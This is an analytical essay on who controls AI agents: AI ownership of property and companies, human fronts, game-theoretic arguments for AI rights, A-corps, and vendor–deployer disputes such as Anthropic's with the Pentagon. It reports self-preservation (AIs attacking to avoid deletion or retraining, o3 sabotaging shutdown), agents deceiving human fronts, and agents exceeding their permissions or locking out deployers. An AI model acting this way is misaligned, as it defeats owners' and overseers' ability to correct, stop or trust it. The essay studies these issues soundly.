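Pearson reports in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that in early summer 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody could hold such an agent accountable, because it has no money to lose and no body to imprison. An agent that owned a corporation would have money to lose, but it might not care about losing it. The more immediate problem for a principal is that the corporation would have no owner other than the agent. In this respect Milei's proposal goes further than the "A-corps" that some legal scholars propose for AI agents, which would have a human owner on record.

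| Arrangement | Who owns the company | Who can remove the agent or close the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLC that uses an agent | Its members | The members | Lawful now |
| Bayern's LLC | Nobody, after the founder leaves | No member; perhaps a court | Bayern's reading of existing statutes |
| Delaware's AIC | One member | The member can do both; the state or a court can close it | Draft bill |
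| Milei's proposal | The agent | No outside owner; the powers of courts would depend on the law's terms | Proposal |

By contrast, legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, according to Alexander and Caviola. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them. Idaho's law, the first, also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, and its supporters were more concerned about those than about AI. Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin list specific things that an AI system may not do, such as own property, hold corporate office or marry.

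The enacted bans change little for now, because AI systems had no legal rights to lose. Alexander and Caviola, who oppose the bans as premature, explain that their main effect is to stop judges from recognizing AI personhood in future cases. The laws also leave open whether something that is not a person may run a corporation. Utah and Tennessee have separate laws that recognize companies governed by blockchain software. A ban on holding corporate office would come closer to blocking an AI manager, but under the internal affairs doctrine, a state with such a ban might still have to accept a Delaware company that has one.

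### What a human front can supply

Without personhood, an agent can't hold property securely, but it may still be able to use property that somebody else holds for it. A person acting as its front can form an LLC, sign a lease, rent a server and pass a bank's identity checks. Pearson suggests that an agent could pay a person to open an account for it, or act through a shell company that has a registered owner but no assets for claimants to collect. The agent could also deceive its front. Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, wrote to officials in the names of Andon Labs' employees, and a more capable agent might convince a freelancer that a human client wanted the account.

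An agent that uses a front risks losing its assets, because the front becomes the legal owner and the agent can't sue. Suppose an agent keeps $50,000 in one person's account and pays that person $1,000 a month. The front can take the balance, which is worth more than four years' pay. If the agent divides the money among ten fronts on the same pay, each can take only $5,000, or five months' pay, but their wages cost $10,000 a month and will use up the whole sum in five months unless the agent earns more. Fronts who don't know they are working for an AI agent may be less likely to take the money, but they may close the account when they find out.

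Bayern's LLC would partly solve the agent's problem. If the front formed the company and then left it, the company would own the money and could sue a front who took it. But the lawsuit could lead a judge to question whether a company without members still existed. The company would also still need a bank and a host, and either could stop serving it.

A front also helps a principal whose money the agent has taken, because the front has a name and an address, and a court can order them to return what is left. The principal still has to trace the money, and a front who has spent it may be unable to repay. An agent can hold cryptocurrency without a front. If the agent alone has the key to the wallet, the principal still has a legal claim to the money, but there may be nobody who can obey an order to return it.

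## Arguments for and against letting AI agents own property

An AI agent that can't own anything depends on people who can take away everything it uses. According to property rights theory, this dependence gives owners their leverage. Some scholars would let AI agents own property because they think the dependence also makes capable agents dangerous. An agent that expects to lose everything, they argue, has no reason to restrain itself.

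### Why owners and agents might attack each other

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by a law professor and a philosopher (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), presents the argument as a game. The AI systems in it have different goals from their owners, can anticipate what people will do, and have "moderate power", meaning that they might escape human control but would run a serious risk by trying.

The owner of such a system has good reason to replace it, because a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than one whose goals overlap by 80%. The law lets the owner delete the old system, and if it resisted, the police and perhaps the army would take the owner's side. The system therefore has a reason to act against anyone who might enforce the owner's decision.

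The game has two players, humans and AIs. Each can either attack the other, which means trying to disable it permanently, or ignore it and pursue its own goals. Shutting down or retraining an AI counts as an attack. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

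If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting and nothing by ignoring them. If humans don't attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that a surprise attack is worth more than peace. If such an attack were worth less than 3,000, neither side would want to break an existing peace.

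Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't help, because they already expect deletion. A legal right not to be deleted might help. Suppose this right guarantees obedient AIs 1,500 and leaves humans with 3,500. The AIs prefer 1,500 to the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the arrangement would fail, because humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AIs obedient and would be left with less than 3,000. The AIs would also know that humans were tempted to repeal a right that reduces their payoff.

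### How trade is meant to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them. A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attack could leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for time on human-owned computers. In their model, enforcing such deals raises each side's payoff from 1 to 3, because each can then trust the other to perform. The AIs also need property rights, because otherwise anyone could confiscate what they earned.

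Each side gains only 3 from a round of trade, compared with 5,000 from an attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, each side has gained more from trade than it would have from an attack.

This comparison is too favourable to trade because it assumes that an attacker forfeits everything it has already earned. In the three-round example in the article's appendix, each round of cooperation adds 4 and a surprise attack yields 10. After two rounds, the AIs can cooperate again and finish with 12, or attack and finish with 10. But if they could keep the 8 from the first two rounds, attacking would give them 18. A war might destroy some of their earnings, but probably not all. The AIs should therefore compare an attack with the trade still to come, and 1,667 past rounds give them no reason not to attack. Salib and Goldstein do specify that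 the number of rounds must have no fixed limit.

Even endless trade may not be enough. Suppose the AIs value each round less than the one before by a fraction r, because they are impatient or because trade might end. All future trade is then worth 3/r, which exceeds 5,000 only if

r < 0.0006

or 0.06% a round. If a round lasts a day, the AIs can discount the future by about 20% a year and still prefer trade. If it lasts a week, the limit is about 3% a year. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and write that including it would generally just require more rounds. Above these rates, however, no number of rounds is enough. An AI that expected its owner to replace it within months would discount the future much faster than this.

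The model also leaves out one factor that favors attack and one that favors trade. An attacker could invest the 5,000 it seized, and a return of 0.1% would bring in 5 a round, more than trade does. But both sides could use their own resources while they traded. If that use were worth 3,000, as in the table, trade would have to add only 2,000, which would take 667 rounds.

Trust matters even when trade is worth more than an attack. If one side expects the other to attack, it should still attack first. Let V be the value of continued trade and p the probability that humans will keep the peace. The AIs should trade only if

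p > 1,000 / (V − 4,000)

AIs need to be more than 50% sure that humans will cooperate if trade is worth 6,000, and about 91% sure if it is worth 5,100. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting rights early, while humans could still dominate AIs, because giving up some of the profit from that dominance would show that humans meant to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence makes the mechanism plausible, but it comes from groups that could not copy themselves or do all of each other's work.

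### What happens when people have less to offer

Humans could sell their land and other resources to AIs, but only once. After that, peace would depend on the value of human work. Salib and Goldstein argue that this value could survive even if AIs became better than humans at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour would give up $500 in earnings to do them, so she is better off paying a slower accountant $300. In the same way, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and use the chips for something more valuable.

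The argument fails if the AI is short of something people also need. An AI short of energy would not want to spend it on keeping less efficient workers alive. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and expect that such an AI would seize the power supply and let humans starve.

Even when people can still find work, it may pay very little, because an AI will not pay a person more than it would spend to do the job without them. If a job takes an hour of chip time worth $100, the AI would pay a person up to $100 to do it. If better software makes chip time worth $1,000 an hour but also cuts the job to ten seconds, the AI would pay less than $3. Salib and Goldstein emphasise that chip time becomes more valuable as AIs improve, but the amount needed to do a worker's job may fall faster than its value rises.

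They conclude that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it preferred conflict, because it would need to win while losing almost nothing or have no use for trade. This overstates how powerful it would have to be, because an AI could attack whenever it expected to gain more than it lost.

Even if peace held, its terms could also become much worse for humans. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each would therefore expect 40% from war and accept any peaceful division that gave it more. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 90%, they would expect 72% from war and reject any peace that left humans with more than 28%. Property rights could cause this shift by letting AIs buy whatever improves their chances of winning.

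Salib and Goldstein would limit this danger by attaching duties to the rights. AIs could not improve their own abilities without human oversight, or buy weapons or political influence. They would have no right to privacy or to copy themselves freely. An AI that broke these rules could lose its property. Under this system, courts and regulators would take over some of the owner's control, and they would need to notice violations in time.

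Letting an ordinary business agent own property brings its owner little safety benefit. Salib and Goldstein classed the AI systems of early 2026 as low-power, because people could reliably control them, and expected rights for such systems to make little difference to catastrophic risk. But the owner could lose a lot. If the agent could sue over its own deletion, the owner might have to pay damages for deleting it, which is the simplest way to withdraw it.

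### Would AIs protect human property to protect their own?

Guive Assadi argues that AIs with property would uphold property rights that also protect humans. They would need those rights to protect them from one another as well as from people. An AI that helped seize human property would weaken the rules that protected its own. Unlike the argument from trade, this one could still apply if people had nothing left to sell.

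One objection is that AIs could take property only from humans. The Portuguese Inquisition confiscated all its victims' assets, and many victims were wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. The historian Pieter Emmer, whom Salib and Goldstein quote, explains that this also harmed other traders. Creditors could not collect from imprisoned merchants, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. The case supports Assadi's claim that selective seizure damages the whole system, but the damage did not stop the Inquisition. AIs might also find it easier to contain the damage, since the line between humans and AIs is clearer than the one the inquisitors drew.

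AIs with political influence could take some of humans' property rights legally, as the British Parliament did to the Grosvenor family through an ordinary change in the law. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants often keep their property without having a vote, because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of dealing with them. This is less reassuring for owners who are no longer useful.

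Assadi's argument also depends on AIs needing protection from each other. Thousands of copies of one model with the same goals might share everything and have little use for property law among themselves. The argument is stronger if many AIs have competing goals and none is powerful enough to defend itself alone.

### Companies that AIs would run

A court must know which AI broke the law before it can take that AI's property as punishment. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a person who asks an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. One of these systems connects the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the systems no longer exist and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

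Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. Delaware's draft bill does not explicitly require identifiable human owners. The company would own the money and compute that the AIs used. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key, and the law would treat anything signed with it as the company's act. The manager could give other agents narrower permissions, such as the right to spend up to $100.

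A public registry would let outsiders check those permissions. If Andon Labs lowered its shop agent's spending limit, for example, a supplier's computer would reject any order above the new limit, even if nobody had told the supplier about the change.

#### How scarce resources would sort the agents

Arbel and colleagues expect competition for resources to determine which copies count as one agent, rather than trying to decide this in advance. Suppose an AI manager has money to book a flight to Istanbul, and a copy of the same model, instructed to book one to Copenhagen, asks for access. If the manager shares the main key, the copy can spend the money on its own flight, and the manager has no legal remedy. The manager therefore has reason to grant narrow permissions first and widen them only as it learns that the copy shares its goals.

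Managers will sometimes get this wrong, and their companies will waste money, run out of compute and stop operating. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to be those whose agents work towards consistent goals. A fine would then matter to the agents in charge, because it would leave them less to spend on those goals.

This process would favour companies that protect their assets, whether or not they behave well. A company that consistently stole without being caught would also survive. A fine would not deter a company already close to bankruptcy, especially since Arbel and colleagues would normally give its owners limited liability.

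It is also uncertain whether agents would regard the company's losses as their own. Arbel and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials by Palisade Research, but resisted less when its instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Since this small change in wording altered its behaviour, it is hard to predict how a model would respond to a threat against a company.

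Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption of A-corps would not be enough, so they would eventually require agents to use them for significant public actions and require businesses to check agents' credentials. A model that copied itself elsewhere would then have trouble buying compute, unless it found even one seller that ignored the rules.

#### Who would control the company

A-corps would leave owners with more power than the rights proposed in *AI Rights for Human Safety* would. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could take all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and close it. They suggest that an owner might instead reward a successful AI manager by letting it spend some of the money on its own goals. This would give the manager something to lose, but only if it trusted the owner not to take the money anyway.

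A manager that held the main key could also obstruct the owner. If the manager could empty the accounts before the owner closed the company, the safety of the owner's assets would depend on the manager. An owner would therefore want the power to cancel the key at the registry without the manager's help.

The proposal could also speed up the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, and voters could ban AIs from critical industries. This is a fair answer to concerns about inequality, but it depends on voters keeping enough power to impose such policies, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

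### Property with no traceable owner

Some AI systems may end up with no known owner. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes a newsletter, collects subscriptions and pays its own bills. If the records of its ownership disappeared, it could keep running. Some owners might arrange this to avoid tax. An untaxed program that prepared tax returns could undercut competitors that paid tax, even if its service was no better.

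The economist Tyler Cowen suggested in 2023 that nobody owns an agent that another agent creates without human instructions. Fagan prefers to assign every such system to an owner, using old rules of property law:

- If people can trace the system to its creator, the creator owns it. This is an application of accession, the rule that gives an owner whatever is closely connected to their existing property.
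- If they cannot trace it but it runs on a physical server that only one person or company uses, that party owns it, also by accession.
- If they cannot trace it and it runs on a large cloud provider's servers, the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody owns it. This is the rule of first possession.
- If taking custody would cost more than the system is worth, the government or a charity could pay a bounty.

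Suppose an ownerless agent and its assets are worth $50,000, but gaining access to them would cost $80,000. Nobody would try without a bounty of more than $30,000. The new owner would also owe tax on the agent's income, so the bounty might need to be larger.

These rules would put a person back in charge, but perhaps not the original principal. Someone who stole an agent could erase the evidence of its ownership and then claim to have found it. Courts would need to give the original owner time to come forward, but this would make capture less attractive. First possession also requires someone to gain access, which may be impossible if only the agent has the key to its cryptocurrency wallet.

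Fagan's approach conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's. A bounty would encourage strangers to hunt for ownerless agents, which would give an agent that wanted to remain independent more reason to hide or defend itself. This matters little for a newsletter program, but with a more capable agent it could recreate the conflict that Salib and Goldstein want property rights to prevent.

### Something to lose and somewhere to go

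Suppose an agent could gain 10 by cheating its owner, who would catch it half the time. If the agent owns nothing, a court can't take anything from it. If it has assets worth 30 to it and would lose them all when caught, it would lose 15 on average by cheating, more than it could gain, so it does better by being honest.

But those assets also improve the agent's outside option. In the earlier bargaining example, assets worth 30 to the agent cut the owner's share from 80 to 65. Letting the agent have them is worthwhile only if the owner would otherwise have lost more than 15 to the cheating.

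An owner could lessen this drawback by having a third party hold the assets and let the agent use them only while it kept its agreements. The agent would then have a reason to keep them, but could not take the assets with it if it left. This would work only if the agent trusted the third party not to hand the assets to the owner even when the agent had kept its agreements.

The owner's floor stays at 60 as long as the agent can't interfere with the owner's own assets. An agent with enough money might be able to, for example by bribing their guards. The owner would therefore want the agent to have enough to deter it from cheating but too little to become independent. If the agent could gain a lot by cheating, there may be no such amount. To deter an agent that could steal 1,000 with the same chance of getting caught, the owner would have to let it hold more than 2,000, and an agent with that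 much might no longer need the owner.

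## Contracts and disputes: control split between model vendors and deployers

Andon Labs can close the email account of Mona, the agent that runs its Stockholm café, but only Google can change the Gemini model that Mona runs on. Google has no say over the café's lease. In the bargaining examples so far, a single owner held all of the principal's assets. Few deployers hold them all, because most rent the model and the machines, and their agents work through accounts on other companies' websites.

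### Who can change, stop or watch an agent

Four parties matter most: the vendor, the cloud host, the deployer, and any outside platform (a shop, bank or messaging service) where the agent uses an account. The table lists what each can normally do, though terms of service differ and may forbid something a party is technically able to do. The vendor has two rows because its powers depend on who runs the model.

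| Party | What it can change or suspend | What it can inspect | How fast | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor running the model on its own service | The model, its filters and any customer's access | Prompts and answers, within its privacy terms | Suspension within hours; retirement of an old model usually after weeks or months of notice | Recover the deployer's money or cancel its contracts |
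| Vendor that has delivered a model to the customer's systems | Only the next version | Whatever the customer chooses to share | As long as it takes to train and test a new model | Stop, alter or watch the copy already running |
| Cloud host | The machines and their network connection | Usage and billing, and sometimes stored files | Minutes | Retrain a vendor's model |
| Deployer | Instructions, permissions, budgets and passwords | Its own logs and the agent's messages | Minutes for a password, months for a model built into many systems | Change a rented model's weights, or keep that model after the vendor retires it |
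| Outside platform | Its own interface, and the agent's access to accounts there | What the agent does on its site | Minutes, once it recognizes the agent | Stop the agent from working elsewhere |

Evidence for the vendor's two rows comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security users. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the running copy or read the prompts. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement instead of patching the copy as a software company would, and the cloud providers and the Pentagon test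 the replacement before anyone uses it.

Anthropic has much more control over its commercial service, where its safeguards check activity in real time and sometimes intervene. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. The CDC could not remove the restriction itself, so Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

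A deployer can also lose a model more slowly, when the vendor retires an old version. The deployer then has to move its agent to another version, which may follow the same instructions differently, so six months of good behavior by the old version is only indirect evidence of how the new one will behave. A deployer that holds its own copy of the old version can delay the change, but it still depends on the vendor for a better model.

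### More ways to stop an agent, and more ways to lose it

If an agent needs assets from four parties, any one of them can stop it, which can protect the principal and everyone else. For example, if each party independently has a 50% chance of noticing a dangerous agent and cutting it off, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them will.

The same arrangement gives the deployer more ways to lose an agent that is working well. If each of the other three parties has a 2% chance per year of cutting off the agent for its own reasons, the deployer has about a 6% chance of losing it each year. The deployer cannot reduce this risk by supervising the agent better.

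Each party may also watch less carefully because it expects the others to watch. If this lowers each party's chance of catching the dangerous agent from 50% to 10%, the four together will catch it only 34% of the time, less often than one careful party would alone. This calculation also assumes that the parties' checks are independent, which is doubtful because all four could miss the same problem if they rely on a log that the agent writes.

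Contracts can leave such gaps even when nobody is careless. Claude Gov includes a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts, but it cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. So the company that knows most about the model's faults cannot see how it behaves in use. The scores offer protection only if someone on the government's side reads them and can act on them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

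The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

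These negotiations were partly about residual control, meaning who decides questions the contract leaves open, such as whether a particular operation counts as prohibited autonomous warfare. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. A clause allowing all lawful uses would have left such decisions to the Pentagon, subject to the law.

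On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

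#### How quickly agencies could leave

The government could stop using Claude quickly where it had made only light use of it. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access at once, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The General Services Administration suspended all of Anthropic's models on USAi, its service for offering AI models to other agencies. Agencies that relied on USAi therefore lost Claude because an intermediary suspended it.

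The Pentagon gave itself 180 days, and Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing services for up to six months. An owner that feared sabotage would normally act faster, but it might have no good way to do so if it had built the model into many systems. Three days after the President's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". A deployer that does this before a dispute has a better fallback.

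Anthropic's refusal also suggests that a customer's threat to leave has limited influence on a vendor. Anthropic gave up the Pentagon's business, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the company presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If the world's largest military customer could not change a vendor's terms by threatening to leave, a café is unlikely to.

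#### Two courts on the vendor's control

The two designations went to different courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set one aside on 27 August. That designation rested on a law about the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage" or "subvert" a national security system. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access that would let it do this, the Pentagon argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" new version. Lin found no articulable reason to expect this. Many technology vendors could hide something harmful in an update, and the Pentagon had not explained why its own tests would miss it. She also concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public.

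The other designation rested on a 2018 law whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court emphasized that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A dispute over an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

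That operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to media reports described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in it. Before the designation, Anthropic chief executive Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

Anthropic also told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch". Bot Mutiny reports that the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

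The courts disagreed mainly about free speech, and less about the technology than the outcomes suggest. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Neither ruling depended on Anthropic being able to stop a copy of its model that was already running. The D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's influence over future versions as enough under the broader law, and it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one.

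The majority was right that a customer with its own copy still depends on the vendor. The copy will keep working, but it will fall behind newer models, and only the vendor decides how those will behave. The same is true of any other company that doesn't release its weights. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the Pentagon replaced Anthropic, it would therefore get more agreeable terms but would still have to test each new version to find out how training had changed the model's behavior.

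Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her reading, the 2018 law covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. The trade group CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling could turn ordinary licence terms into security risks. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. His concern is reasonable, but it is mostly a reason to choose another supplier, which the Pentagon could do without the designation.

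The designation under the 2018 law is still in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was continuing in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

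### The June 2026 access order

A government can also cut off a deployer's agent through the vendor, even when the deployer has done nothing to attract its attention. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order applied to them "whether inside or outside the United States".

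Anthropic switched off both models for everyone the same day, including American customers, whom the order did not cover. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time.

The government was worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm describes the order as the first known use of American export controls of this kind. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the text. Customers therefore could not read the order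 that had stopped their agents or contest its reasoning.

In late June the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of approved organizations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable. By then Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards against cyber misuse and agreed to cooperate more closely with the government, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The restored model may therefore have refused some customer requests it had previously accepted.

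How much a customer lost depended on how well it could switch to another model. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. Suppose a company earned $10,000 a day from an agent that ran on Fable 5. Without a substitute, it would have lost $190,000 over the 19 days. If it earned nothing for two days while moving the agent to Opus 4.8, then $8,000 a day afterward, it would have lost $54,000.

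The order also shows that divided control can protect people. If a model is dangerous, a vendor that runs it centrally can stop every customer's agents within hours, including those whose deployers have not noticed a problem. In June, however, Anthropic could not separate the users the order covered from the rest. Better identity checks would have spared American customers, but would also have required Anthropic to know more about everyone who used its models.

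### When an outside platform refuses the agent

A shop that blocks automated customers can stop a shopping agent from buying anything, even if the agent has a cooperative vendor, a working server and a willing user. The *Delegation Rights* paper by Zhang and Xu examines who should decide whether the agent is allowed in. The user owns neither the shop's servers nor its software, but she has an account and may place orders by hand. Nobody has settled whether she may have an agent place them for her.

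The paper defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated agent use the privileges she already has. She can revoke this authority at any time. The agent represents her but never owns the account, and it may do only what she is allowed to do. The right does not entitle the agent to collect data in bulk, evade security checks or ignore limits on how often it may send requests.

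Two disputes motivated Zhang and Xu's model. One is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose agent can shop for its users. Such an agent saves people time by comparing prices and reviews, but it can also disrupt advertising, burden servers and make fraud harder to detect. The other is between the Chinese messaging app WeChat and Doubao, an AI assistant from ByteDance. An agent that reads a user's messages also reads messages from friends who never agreed to it. Zhang and Xu treat each case as an example of a type of dispute and do not judge who was legally right.

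#### Three ways to assign control

Under platform control, the platform may refuse any agent. Under user control, it must accept any agent the user has authorized. Under certified delegation, it must accept authorized agents that meet a standard for matters such as security, record-keeping and data use, and may refuse all others.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the results. Suppose an agent would add 120 to what the user and the shop would gain if the user shopped by hand, provided the user, the agent's provider and the platform all cooperate. Before the three bargain, the provider must spend 42 to adapt the agent to this shop. An agent without safeguards does 20 of harm to other people, and safeguards that prevent the harm cost 5.

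Zhang and Xu divide the gain by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the three could join. If the platform can refuse the agent, nobody gains anything until all three have joined, so each gets 40. Now suppose the platform must accept the agent, and the user and the provider can gain 60 without the platform's active help. They then get 50 each, and the platform gets 20.

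| Who decides | Provider's share | Provider's profit | Harm to others | Net gain for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | 40 | –2, so it does not adapt the agent | None | 0 |
| User control | 50 | 8 | 20 | 58 |
| Certified delegation | 50 | 3 | None | 73 |

Platform control fails here because the provider expects the platform to take part of the return once the 42 is spent. User control solves this hold-up problem, but the provider has no reason to pay for safeguards that mostly benefit others. Certification makes the safeguards a condition of access, so a provider without them would return to platform control and lose 2.

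The advantage of certification depends on its cost. If it cost 10 instead of 5, the provider would lose 2 and not take part, even though the total gain to everyone would still have been 68. Zhang and Xu's simulations are also illustrations, not estimates of the size of any real dispute. They conclude that user control is more attractive where the agent creates most of the value, as in shopping, and platform control is more attractive where other people's privacy is at stake, as in messaging.

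Certification would also add another party with power over the agent. Whoever sets the standard could make it so demanding that only large providers could meet it, or withdraw the certificate of an agent that a business relies on. Models are updated often, and a certificate for one version is weak evidence about the next. The right would protect the user only against the platform, so a certified agent that ran on Fable 5 would still have stopped on 12 June.

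Even so, the proposal fits the principal's interests fairly well. It would stop a platform from cutting off a useful agent merely because it is automated, and the user could still revoke the agent's access herself. It would give her a stronger claim against the platform without giving the agent any rights against her.

### Open-weight models run by the deployer

A deployer can remove the vendor's control by downloading an open-weight model and running it itself. No vendor can then suspend the deployer's access, retire the model or replace the version the deployer has tested with one that behaves differently. The deployer can also record all inputs and outputs and retrain the model for its own work.

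The deployer still depends on others. A cloud host can stop the machines it rents out, and a deployer that buys its own needs electricity and a network connection. In either case, a shop or bank can refuse the agent, whatever model it uses. The deployer also takes on work that the vendor used to do, such as finding faults in the model and keeping enough processors available on busy days.

Several safeguards disappear along with the vendor. No outside company checks prompts in real time or notices when many customers have the same problem. The deployer, or anyone who gains access to its copy of the model, can retrain it to remove refusals. An order like the one in June would also have much less effect, since a government would have to find and stop every operator separately. A deployer worried about losing its agent will see this as an advantage, but it also makes a dangerous model harder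 to stop.

The vendor's ability to shut off the model can also protect the deployer. If an agent on a vendor's service locked its deployer out of the business's accounts, the vendor could still stop the model. With open weights, the deployer would need access to the machine running the agent to stop it, and a copy that the agent had moved to someone else's machine could keep running.

The best open-weight models are also generally less capable than the best closed ones. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, such as Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Organizations that cannot use Chinese models, presumably including the Pentagon, would have fewer to choose from.

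For most businesses, a somewhat weaker model is a good enough fallback if a vendor withdraws, because it is far better than having none. The gap matters more where the agent has to outperform a rival's, as in trading or computer security. Average benchmark scores can also understate the gap on the particular task a business needs.

A deployer can use a vendor's best model every day and keep an open-weight model in reserve, provided that it tests the reserve. If the vendor had withdrawn every model for 19 days, the company that earned $10,000 a day on Fable 5 would have lost $190,000 without a replacement. An open-weight model that earned $7,000 a day would have limited the loss to $64,000 if the company could switch in one day, or to $106,000 if the switch took a week because nobody had tested the model beforehand.

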